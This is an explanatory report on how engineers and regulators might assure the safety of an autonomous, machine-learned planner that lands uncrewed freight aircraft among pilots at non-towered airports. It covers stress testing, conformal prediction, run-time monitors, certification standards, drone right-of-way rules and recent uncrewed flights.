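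Another approach is to start with a small fleet. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a new aircraft type initially needs only enough evidence to cover its first six months with a few aircraft, rather than its whole working life. Those months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger fleet.

This works only if engineers already have good reason to trust the software. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees T hours without a failure, should give only even odds that the next T hours will also be free of failures. In the 2014 paper, the initial confidence comes from careful development, which can make it probable that a program has no faults. It is hard to argue that SoRTS is probably free of faults, because it sometimes came too close to another aircraft even in its simplest simulations.

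Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. For example, assessors of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant used a target of one failure per 10,000 demands for its safety system. Showing this with 99 percent confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 independent tests, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). That is achievable, but at one failure per 10,000 landings, a fleet of 100 aircraft each making 1,000 landings a year would have ten failures a year.

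### Simulated traffic

Simulation can produce flying hours much faster. A thousand computers, each simulating traffic at 100 times normal speed, would complete 3 million flying hours in 30 hours. Designers of collision-avoidance systems already rely on simulation, and one test of ACAS X used 75 million simulated encounters.

Even so, simulating ordinary traffic wastes most of the effort on flights where nothing happens. Katz and colleagues describe importance sampling, which makes dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change:

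P ≈ (1/N) × Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

P is the probability of a near midair collision, N is the number of simulated encounters, and fᵢ is 1 if encounter i ends in a near midair collision and 0 otherwise. The probability of encounter xᵢ is p in real traffic and q in the simulation. If pilots turn without warning 100 times as often in the simulation as in real traffic, each near midair collision that results is given a weight of 1/100.

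The method depends on knowing p, which nobody knows well for a traffic pattern. The usual encounter models leave out pilots' reactions to each other. Underhill and Weinert (2021), in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, point out that the models also come from recordings of aircraft with transponders, so researchers have to judge how well the models represent airplanes without transponders.

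In *Simple Pattern Traffic Generation for Automated Flight Research in Non-Towered Traffic Patterns*, Hill, Patterson and Gregory describe a NASA program that generates traffic specifically for non-towered airports. The program can bring airplanes in on any leg, extend the downwind leg, turn them onto base early or late, or send them around. It generates a flight in a second or two. Researchers can set the landing times, for instance to make two airplanes arrive 14 seconds apart.

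The program varies each flight at random, but most flights stay close to the standard pattern. Hill and colleagues designed it this way partly to give other researchers clear examples for developing their software. On most legs, the speed stays within 15 percent of the normal pattern speed. The Cessna 340 at Watsonville flew its approach at about twice the recommended speed, far outside that range.

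The simulated airplanes also ignore each other, even when two of them are about to collide. The program is therefore useful for testing whether a planner can find a gap, but it can't show whether a real pilot would make room or turn into the same gap.

Real flights can check some of a simulator's assumptions. While developing ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters and used the results to correct their simulations. A nine-month trial in ordinary operations then led to further changes in the system's traffic alerts and tracking, according to Katz and colleagues. Similar tests of an uncrewed freighter would have to include pilots who don't know what it will do, because most people who encounter it at a small airport wouldn't know either.

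### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing uses a simulator to find likely ways for a system to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X. A search program controls the random events in the simulation, such as when a pilot starts to climb. It doesn't need to know how the system under test works. Each simulated encounter gets a score:

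score = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ) − d

Here p(xₜ) is the probability of the random event at step t, and d is the closest distance between the aircraft. Once that distance is small enough to count as a near midair collision, the search stops counting d. The search therefore favors events that bring the aircraft together and, among those, the most likely ones. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, the same method SoRTS uses to find safe paths.

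The program found near midair collisions in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. The researchers chose starting situations that were likely to end badly, so these are not failure rates. In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb, so the climb started from below the other aircraft.

Aircraft coordinate in pairs by exchanging messages about which one should climb. With three aircraft, the search found rare cases in which all three received conflicting messages. The system then gave all three the same vertical rate to follow, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

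Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older TCAS did not. They searched from 2,700 starting situations and found 28 such encounters, all rare in actual operations. Comparisons like this could help engineers check whether retraining a planner had introduced new mistakes.

Others have applied the method more widely. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that it uncovered more failures than other search methods did, and that those failures were more likely to occur. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

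A search that finds no failures doesn't prove the system is safe, because it may have missed one. The results also depend on how the simulated pilots behave. In the ACAS X tests, they always obeyed, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The simulation also left out the traffic alerts that come before these instructions. Those alerts would have made some of the sudden maneuvers found in the tests less likely.

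In a traffic pattern, the random events would include other pilots' turns, speeds and radio calls, and a forecasting network might supply their probabilities. If that network had learned only from TrajAir, it might give a very fast straight-in approach almost no probability. The search would then rank a Watsonville-style collision far down its list, for the same reason that the planner was unprepared for it.

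A simulator can show failures that would not happen in reality and miss ones that would. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that tests a few scenarios on the real system, learns how the results differ from the simulator's, and uses this to choose the next tests. The method also favors scenarios unlike those already tested.

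On driving, robot-arm and walking-robot tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random testing or other methods with the same number of tests on the "real" system. But in two of the four tasks, that system was a more demanding simulation. The method could help choose which encounters to fly with a Caravan, but it is designed to find many different failures rather than to calculate how often they happen.

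### Rules that nobody has written down

All these tests need a definition of failure. The published standard for ACAS X includes the decision logic as computer code, so a manufacturer can check its product against it. No equivalent exists for landing among visual traffic. The FAA's advice leaves room for judgment, and nobody has written down every local custom.

A planner can follow every written rule and still cause danger. For example, the landing rule in the planner by Aloor and colleagues doesn't account for other aircraft. Engineers could add rules requiring left turns and a minimum distance of 1,500 feet from other aircraft. But suppose the Caravan turns onto final 1.2 nautical miles ahead of a business jet flying 50 knots faster. If the jet's pilot breaks off the approach in time, the Caravan will have flown the pattern correctly, but it will have kept the minimum distance only because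 the jet's pilot avoided it.

A better requirement might be that the Caravan never force another pilot to take avoiding action. To check this, a tester would need to know what the jet's pilot would have done otherwise and whether the maneuver was necessary. Recordings of aircraft positions don't show either.

Designers can discover missing requirements by trying a system and asking people about it. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning for ACAS X, during which engineers repeatedly measured its safety and unnecessary alerts, then adjusted it. Airlines, regulators and pilots' associations can disagree about how to balance the two, so researchers have also developed ways to infer people's priorities from their choices. A freighter's designers could similarly ask pilots to judge its landings. But each correction changes the planner, so the hours flown before it no longer count in full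 as evidence of safety.

### New airports and changed behavior

A learned planner may meet traffic unlike anything in its training data, a problem called distribution shift. The most obvious cause is a new airport, because each forecasting network has learned the layout of only one. *ASCENT* attributes this limitation to the shortage of recordings from different non-towered airports.

*Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025) describes a way to train a network with less local data. The network first learns from many recordings at one airport, then from a few at another, in this case Dublin. It works with direction and speed instead of latitude and longitude so that it doesn't memorize the first airport's layout. The network is meant to generate realistic flights, which could also provide simulated traffic for testing. If a planner were trained this way, however, each retrained version would need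 its own evidence of safety, and the United States has more than 4,000 public-use airports for ordinary airplanes that lack a tower.

The autonomous aircraft can also cause a shift itself. The Butler recordings show how pilots behave around other human pilots. Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues suggest that pilots may have to leave more room around an autonomous aircraft that doesn't understand the radio. Other pilots might learn that the aircraft always yields and start turning in front of it. Either change would make the original recordings less useful, and would begin only after the aircraft was in service.

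### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error with a known probability to any forecast. It doesn't require the network to be accurate or the errors to follow a bell curve. Engineers set aside some recorded flights that the network has not trained on, then measure how far each forecast was from the aircraft's actual position. They sort those errors and use one of the largest as the radius of a circle around each new forecast. With n errors and an acceptable failure probability of α, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where:

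k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 errors and an α of 5 percent, k is 95. If the new flight is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors. So there is at least a 95 percent chance that its error is no larger than the 95th smallest of the original errors, and therefore that the aircraft is inside the circle.

The guarantee needs one assumption, exchangeability, which *Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments Using Data-Driven Koopman Operators and Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines as the data being equally likely in any order. New flights must therefore be as similar to the old ones as the old ones are to each other. Moving to a different airport breaks this assumption. The planner's own presence can also break it, because the old flights contain no pilots reacting to the planner.

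Researchers have applied conformal prediction elsewhere in aviation. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses it to watch for danger during test flights, and *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses it to locate a runway in camera images. The assumption is easier to satisfy for a runway than for another pilot, because a runway doesn't move in response to the approaching aircraft. Some versions of the method tolerate some distribution shift, but someone has to decide how much to allow for.

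Even with perfect exchangeability, the guarantee has three limits that matter in a traffic pattern:

- It is an average over all flights. If 2 percent of pilots do something unusual and the circle misses every one of them, it can still reach 95 percent overall by including 97 percent of the ordinary flights.
- It applies to one aircraft at a time. With three other aircraft and a 95 percent circle for each, the guaranteed chance that all three stay inside is only 85 percent.
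- Very small failure probabilities need a lot of data. For an α of one in a million, the method needs at least 999,999 recorded errors, because with fewer it can't set any finite radius.

The circles may also be too large to use. With the errors from the Georgia Tech test, a circle that included just 75 percent of aircraft would need a radius of at least 0.58 km, before the planner added the 1,500-foot separation.

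### Noticing unfamiliar traffic

A monitor could warn when current traffic is unlike the training data. One common design uses several networks trained separately on the same task. Their outputs tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations, so a large difference serves as a warning. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) combines such a group of networks with conformal prediction and adds a safe backup controller for unfamiliar situations.

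Such a monitor could probably flag an airplane approaching at 180 knots. It would be less likely to flag a pilot who flies a normal downwind leg and then turns in front of the Caravan, because the track looks ordinary until the turn. The networks can also all make the same error, because they were trained on the same recordings.

### Random choices and large networks

Because the planner by Aloor and colleagues picks its moves partly at random, it may choose different moves in two identical situations. It also searches until its time runs out, so on a slower computer it may examine fewer options and choose a different move.

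This makes a single successful test less informative. If the planner chooses a dangerous move 1 percent of the time in some situation, testers need to repeat that situation 299 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. They would have to do the same for every other situation they wanted to test.

Engineers can remove most of this variation. SoRTS chooses the move its search has tried most often, and engineers can fix the number of searches and the starting point of the random-number generator. The planner would then always give the same answer to the same input, though that answer could still be a bad one. A radar reading that differed by a few meters could also still lead the planner to choose a different move.

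Neural-network verification proves what a network will do for every input in a given range. Many networks consist of simple units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Once it is settled which units output zero and which pass their input on, the network reduces to linear equations. But a network with 300 such units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

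The small networks that compress the ACAS X tables were among the first practical test cases for programs that verify neural networks. Reluplex, a program published in 2017, checked ACAS Xu networks with 300 units each by splitting the problem into cases only when necessary. In an example from Katz and colleagues, such programs can check that the network always advises an upward maneuver when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below.

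Later programs can handle larger networks, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units. The part of the Georgia Tech predictor that reads an aircraft's track has 448 channels across its layers, each covering 11 seconds of positions. That is nearly 5,000 values, compared with 300 units in an ACAS Xu network. *ASCENT* uses attention, which multiplies values that both depend on the input, so the simple on-or-off method doesn't work for the whole network.

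Verifying a predictor also requires a property worth proving. A program might prove that a network never forecasts an impossible turn or speed. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the forecasts are right, because nobody has a formula for what another pilot will do. The planner also searches, samples moves and interprets radio calls, so even fully verifying the predictor wouldn't verify the whole planner.

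### A simple monitor for a complex planner

An aircraft can tolerate one planner's mistakes by carrying three planners and following the majority. This works well if the planners fail independently. If each makes a dangerous choice on one approach in 1,000, two or more will do so together on about three approaches in a million. But if a tenth of those mistakes are common to all three, the rate is about 100 in a million, more than 30 times higher. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming independence for very reliable software, even when separate teams write the programs. Planners trained on the same recordings are likely to share even more of their mistakes.

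Run-time assurance uses a simpler program to monitor a complex one. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes this design for aircraft. The planner proposes a move, and the monitor checks it against a safety limit. If the move fails the check, a switch gives control to a backup, which flies a simple maneuver that engineers have tested thoroughly.

The monitor checks only whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe after the planner's move, not whether the move is the best one. If the aircraft starts with a safe way out, and the monitor accepts only moves that preserve one, the aircraft will always have one. Engineers can then concentrate on proving that the monitor, the switch and the backup work, however complex the planner is.

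The timing matters because a SoRTS move lasts 20 seconds, during which an aircraft at 120 knots flies two-thirds of a nautical mile. The monitor has to check for a way out at every point along that path, or interrupt the move partway through. It also has to allow for what other aircraft might do during the move. It will reject many normal approaches if it assumes they could turn in any direction, but it may repeat the planner's mistakes if it relies on the planner's forecasts.

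The monitor also depends on the aircraft's sensors. If the radar and cameras miss an antique airplane on base, the planner and the monitor will both treat that space as empty. Giving the monitor its own sensor would help only if that sensor detected airplanes that the others miss.

### Going around

The backup also needs a safe maneuver to fly, because an airplane can't stop in midair. Close to the runway, this is usually a go-around, in which the aircraft adds power, climbs and either rejoins the pattern or leaves the area. A go-around keeps the aircraft away from a blocked runway but puts it back among the other traffic.

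Suppose the Caravan goes around while a Cessna that has just taken off is half a nautical mile ahead. If the Cessna climbs out at 70 knots and the Caravan at 100, the Caravan catches up in a minute. The Cessna's pilot can't see behind and may be about to turn left onto the crosswind leg.

The Caravan can reduce the risk by moving to one side. Hill and colleagues' traffic generator includes two kinds of go-around, one over the runway and one along the upwind leg. If the Caravan flies 30 degrees to the right of the runway's direction for 20 seconds at 100 knots, it moves about 1,700 feet sideways, slightly more than the 1,500-foot minimum. In a left-hand pattern, moving right takes it away from the Cessna's expected turn, but a helicopter may be using that side.

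Leaving the area takes longer. Jets may fly the pattern at 1,500 feet, and other pilots may cross the airport at the same height, so the Caravan might climb straight ahead to 2,000 feet before turning. If it starts at 200 feet and climbs at 750 feet per minute, the climb takes 2.4 minutes and covers four nautical miles. Aircraft leaving the airport use the same route, and an aircraft approaching the opposite end of the runway would be flying toward the Caravan.

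A late go-around may not prevent a collision. At Watsonville, the pilot of the Cessna 152 announced that he was going around just before the collision. A monitor would have to act while there was still room, so it would sometimes abandon approaches that would have ended safely. Each false alarm also adds another circuit, which increases the chance of encountering another aircraft.

NASA's queue for instrument weather dealt with this by reserving a waiting level for each aircraft before letting it in. On a clear day, a monitor could apply a similar rule, letting the Caravan join the pattern only if it would have room for another circuit after a go-around. With two other airplanes evenly spaced on circuits of five and a half minutes, the gaps are 165 seconds, enough to leave a minute ahead and a minute behind. With three, the gaps shrink to 110 seconds, which is too short for that, and the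 Caravan would have to wait outside or divert to another airport unless someone made room. The monitor would also have to count every airplane in the pattern, including any that doesn't broadcast its position.

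## What regulators require and what has flown

Regulators assess the safety of an airliner's flight-control software by checking how engineers developed it, because proving it safe through a billion hours of test flights is impractical. This works well when someone wrote every line of the software for a stated reason, but badly for a planner that learned from recordings.

### How aviation software gets approved

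Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if a function failed, which determines how strictly they have to develop its software. The usual standard, DO-178C, has five levels of strictness. RTCA publishes it, along with the detect-and-avoid standard.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as a fatal crash | A | 71 | Every condition that can change a decision |
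| Hazardous | B | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | D | 26 | No set amount of code |
| None | E | 0 | Nothing |

Engineers write requirements for the whole system, break them down into software requirements, and write code to meet those. At the stricter levels, they must trace every requirement to code and a test, and every piece of code to a requirement.

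Suppose a program orders a go-around if the runway is blocked, or if the aircraft is both too high and too fast. These three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for level A. In the first three, with the runway clear, the program orders a go-around when the aircraft is both too high and too fast, and continues the approach when it is only too high or only too fast. In the fourth, the aircraft is only too high but the runway is blocked, so the program orders a go-around. Together, the tests show that each condition can change the decision by itself.

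Regulators want an airliner to have a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. FAA guidance for smaller airplanes allows about one in 100 million hours for an airplane of the Caravan's weight. Engineers can calculate such rates for parts that wear out, but they rely on a strict development process for software instead of calculating a rate.

A planner that picks the wrong gap in the traffic could cause a midair collision, so it would start near the top of the table. A simple monitor that can overrule the planner might allow a lower level, because the planner could then cause a collision only if the monitor failed too.

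A neural network can pass the code tests even if its behavior has barely been tested. Most of its code is a few loops that multiply and add, so a handful of inputs may be enough to run every line and both outcomes of every decision. The tests would then be complete even if nobody had tried the network on a twin-engine airplane flying straight in at 180 knots. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and no requirement specifies whether one of them should be 0.37 or 0.38. In a paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acknowledges that learned behavior "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

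### New rules for learned software

EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which moves much of the checking from the code to the data and the training. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the agency wanted developers to show that their data are correct, complete and representative. EASA described the main challenge as guaranteeing that a system trained on samples will perform adequately on data it has not seen.

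TrajAir, the collection of recordings from Butler, would probably fall short on the first part because it leaves out most of a long straight-in approach and many aircraft that don't broadcast. A developer could use it to support a claim about ordinary circuits at Butler, but not about all the traffic there.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to fit the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments on the first proposal closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September.

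Whether a system fits within the proposal depends on its learning technique and the role left to people, not on whether it handles perception or planning. Level 1 systems assist a person, and level 2 systems cooperate with one. The forecasting networks described earlier learned by supervised training, or something close to it, so one that advised a pilot on board could fit within the proposal. If the same network helped a Caravan choose its own gap in traffic with nobody on board, it would probably belong to level 3, "advanced automation", which the proposal leaves out.

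In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of a new concept paper that explores level 3, including operations where the human is remote or absent. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Comments closed on August 12. But the concept paper is technical guidance, and developers can't yet treat it as a settled route to approval.

Most current products are more modest. EASA invited developers to enter AI systems in a competition in September, and one of the ten finalists was a cockpit program that helps crews compare options. Ryan reported that its maker told prospective users the pilot "remains the decision-maker". In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, calls "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track how they reach decisions.

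The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It favors starting with uses where a failure would do little harm and building up experience from there. The roadmap covers AI in general and does not exclude planning, but it is a strategy and gives developers no method for getting a planner approved.

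The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been writing the missing method as a joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025, and its first version concentrates on supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service.

| Document | Standing | Learned perception | A learned planner with nobody aboard |
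|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, published in 2024 | In scope, without a detailed method | In scope, without a detailed method |
| EASA's first proposal | Awaiting responses to comments in September 2026 | Covered if it assists or works with a person | Outside, as level 3 |
| EASA's new concept paper | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Covered | Explored |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft in 2025 | Covered if trained before service | Covers at most the networks trained by supervised learning |

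The last row matters for a planner like SoRTS, which combines a trained forecasting network with a search program. A developer might be able to use the new standard for the network and DO-178C for the search, but meeting both standards would not show that the combined system chooses safe gaps.

Freight companies can avoid most of this by not using machine learning in the parts that control the aircraft. In 2023 the FAA accepted Reliable Robotics' certification plan, which the company said relied on existing regulations, with no special conditions or exemptions. That route suits software with conventional requirements, but it's much harder to see how a planner trained on pilots' landings could be certified that way.

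### Who sees and avoids when nobody is on board

The American right-of-way rule, § 91.113, requires "each person operating an aircraft" to keep watch to see and avoid others. If the cockpit is empty, the simplest way to comply is to have a person watch from the ground or from a second airplane flying alongside, but that would be too expensive for routine freight. Otherwise the operator has to persuade the FAA that sensors can replace that person.

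At present, a drone operator who wants to fly beyond visual line of sight, too far away for the pilot to watch the drone, needs a waiver or exemption, which is granted case by case. The operator must explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office. The FAA states in *Chapter 11. Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, part of its manual for pilots, that the pilot of any unmanned aircraft still has "the ultimate responsibility to avoid manned aircraft traffic".

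A remote pilot can only meet that responsibility if the information arrives in time. Sievers and colleagues write that detect-and-avoid systems need minimal delay. If a Caravan and a faster twin are closing at 300 knots, and it takes three seconds in total for a warning to reach the remote pilot and a command to come back, the aircraft get about 1,500 feet closer in that time. That is the entire well-clear distance used near airports. The Caravan therefore needs to be able to turn away by itself, even when the radio link works perfectly.

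If it does, the remote pilot is responsible for a decision that software made. The FAA's proposed rule for drones deals with this by moving responsibility to the operating company. There would be no individual pilot certificate, and drones would have to detect and avoid other aircraft automatically, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*. AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?* calls this "a huge structural shift" because safety would depend less on pilots' judgment and more on design requirements and automated safeguards.

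### Part 108 and the airplane without a transmitter

That proposal, which the FAA published on August 7, 2025, would create Part 108 of the federal aviation regulations. According to EAA (2025), an association of amateur aircraft builders and other recreational pilots, the White House had wanted a final rule by February 2026. Congress set a later deadline of December 7, 2026. Four days before that deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under White House review, where it had been since July 10, so its terms could still change.

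The proposed Part 108 would not cover an uncrewed Caravan, because it is limited to drones of up to 1,320 pounds and a loaded Caravan can weigh more than six times that. The drones would also have to stay within 400 feet of the ground in most places, far below the usual traffic pattern. The proposal still matters to the freight companies because the FAA would be giving uncrewed aircraft priority over some airplanes with people in them for the first time.

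The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice asking for more comments, sets out the exceptions. A drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless at least one of these applied:

- the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved portable device;
- they were in the controlled airspace around major airports (class B or C);
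- the crewed aircraft was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- they were over the most densely populated kind of area.

An antique airplane with no transmitter would therefore keep its priority while landing at a non-towered airport but could lose it a few miles away.

The notice would require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast, but only in class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Most non-towered airports are outside both. A drone near one would still have to give way to an antique airplane that doesn't broadcast, but it might carry nothing that could detect it. On a normal three-degree descent, an airplane drops below 400 feet about 1.3 nautical miles from touchdown, so the two could meet on final approach.

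The FAA's *Flying Near Airports* (2024) tells drone pilots at airports in uncontrolled airspace to avoid traffic patterns and yield to all other aircraft. Staying out of the pattern would solve most of the problem, but an autonomous freighter has to join the pattern to land.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Many pilots objected that they would have to yield to something they couldn't see, or that the rule would change as they flew from one area to the next. The first objection can be checked with the formula for spotting aircraft used by Underhill and colleagues. Suppose a light airplane and a delivery drone approach head-on at a closing speed of 130 knots, in five miles of visibility, and the drone's visible area from the front is five square feet. The airplane's pilot has about a 7 percent chance of seeing the drone with 12.5 seconds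 left to react. The chance of seeing another Cessna was a little under 50 percent.

NAAA, the trade association for crop-dusting pilots, warned that the proposal would "severely compromise" the safety of their work. It pointed to "shielded areas", including the space within 50 feet of power lines, where drones would not have to yield to any aircraft, even one broadcasting its position. The FAA defines these as places where it expects no crewed aircraft, but crop dusters routinely work at that height.

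The FAA also considered requiring a transmitter in every aircraft that flies below 500 feet, but decided this was "not tenable" because of the cost and burden, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. It planned instead to approve a cheap portable device that pilots could carry to keep their right of way. Some commenters still preferred a transmitter requirement, while others thought drones should carry the sensors, at their operators' expense. The FAA replied that this second group had not solved the practical problems others had raised. In January 2026, it reopened comments for 14 days, mostly to ask what portable devices existed and how well they worked.

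None of these devices would allow two-way communication between a drone and a pilot. Small-drone pilots can listen to the CTAF, but transmitting on it may break communications law. Remote pilots of larger aircraft can use the radio. GAO found that existing technology allows no two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, and recommended that the FAA plan specific steps toward it. The FAA answered that "efforts are underway", according to Unmanned Airspace.

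### What has flown

Uncrewed aircraft have used civil airports for years. A book from the National Academies Press mentions military Reaper drones at Syracuse, New York, and Heron drones that took off and landed autonomously at Golden Triangle Regional Airport in Mississippi. Small drones have flown far more often, and Zipline alone had passed a million commercial deliveries by April 2024. But small drones are supposed to stay out of traffic patterns, so their record provides little evidence about how to join one.

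The flights most relevant to freight are more recent.

| Aircraft | Place and date | Control tower | People on board | Remote supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Robotics' Caravan | Hollister, California, 2023 | No | None | Yes |
| Merlin Labs' test airplane | Alaska, 2023 | Not at some airfields | Safety pilots | No |
| King Air with Garmin Autoland | Near Denver, December 2025 | Yes | Two pilots | No |
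| Elroy Air's Chaparral | Houma, Louisiana, August 2026 | Yes | None | Yes |
| Reliable Robotics' Caravan | Albuquerque, October 2026 | Yes | Not specified by the FAA | Yes |

Elroy Air's Chaparral, which takes off vertically and can carry more than 500 pounds, spent a week flying medical supplies, spare parts and water from Houma-Terrebonne Airport, partly over houses. Popa (2026) reports in *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana* that controllers handled it along with the rest of the traffic, so a controller decided which aircraft went first. Elroy Air called the flights autonomous, while AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted EVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) called them remotely piloted.

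The Albuquerque flights belonged to the same federal trial program, and a controller set the order there too. According to Ryan, the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was on board, but other coverage mentioned one. The next stage could be more informative, because Reliable Robotics plans cargo flights from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado. Durango's airport has airline service but has long operated without a control tower, so an arriving Caravan would have to fit in with other traffic, though a safety pilot or remote pilot might still handle that.

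Reliable Robotics has flown a Caravan with nobody on board at Hollister, an airport without a tower. The flight lasted about 12 minutes, and a remote pilot supervised it from a control center about 50 miles away. It showed that the company's system could taxi, take off and land, which is different from deciding whether to extend the downwind leg for a jet.

Merlin Labs builds a system that flies the airplane and is meant to understand controllers' spoken instructions. In an Alaskan trial partly funded by the FAA, the system flew cargo routes from takeoff to touchdown, including to remote airfields. Safety pilots on board could look out of the window and take over if another airplane appeared.

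Garmin Autoland has the strongest claim to having flown without human help in an emergency. In December 2025 a King Air lost cabin pressure on its way from Aspen, and the system took over and landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and chose to let Autoland continue. It picked the airport and the path, but it can't detect other traffic, and controllers kept other aircraft out of its way.

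No published account appears to describe an uncrewed aircraft that planned its own path through mixed traffic at a non-towered airport. Each of these flights met some of those conditions. Hollister had no tower and an empty cockpit, and Houma had other traffic. In research, planners such as SoRTS have chosen their own paths among other aircraft, but only in a simulator. A company or military program may have gone further without publishing it.

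The FAA is planning more trials. It will choose eight state, local, tribal or territorial governments to test small drones, including on airport grounds (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*). The tests may produce useful evidence about sharing an airport, though small drones don't need a place in the landing order.

### Whether pilots will share the pattern

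A freighter at a non-towered airport would depend on other pilots to cooperate, and there is little evidence about how willing they are. In a September 2026 study, Selim Ozyurek asked 52 pilots at a flight school in southwest Michigan about two imaginary flights in a Cessna 172, both in clear weather with uncrewed aircraft flying in the region. Remote pilots controlled the uncrewed aircraft in one scenario, and the aircraft were autonomous in the other. The surveyed pilots' willingness to fly did not differ significantly between the two, according to *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* (Ryan, 2026).

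Ozyurek rightly called the result "inconclusive". With two answers from each of 52 people, the comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference about 0.4 times as large as the typical variation between people, and would often miss a smaller one. Every participant also read about the remotely piloted aircraft first, so the order may have affected their answers. Participants averaged only 168 flight hours, and some of the groups by pilot rating had only one to three members.

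The bigger limitation is that the uncrewed aircraft in both cases were kept apart from other aircraft. A pilot may care much more about who is flying an aircraft that turns base just ahead than one that will never come near.

A 2022 study by Lakshmi Vempati, Sabrina Woods and Scott Winter came closer to that situation. They asked 380 American pilots about sharing airspace with highly automated air taxis. Professional pilots were more willing to do so when each air taxi had a pilot on board than when someone monitored it remotely. This doesn't contradict the Michigan survey, because Ozyurek compared having a remote pilot with having no pilot, rather than with having one on board.

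Neither study put anyone in a traffic pattern. The pilots who shared a simulated airport with SoRTS did fly in one, but most of them mistook the software for a human. Pilots at a real airport would know which airplane was uncrewed, perhaps from its radio calls, and a survey can't show how they would treat it.
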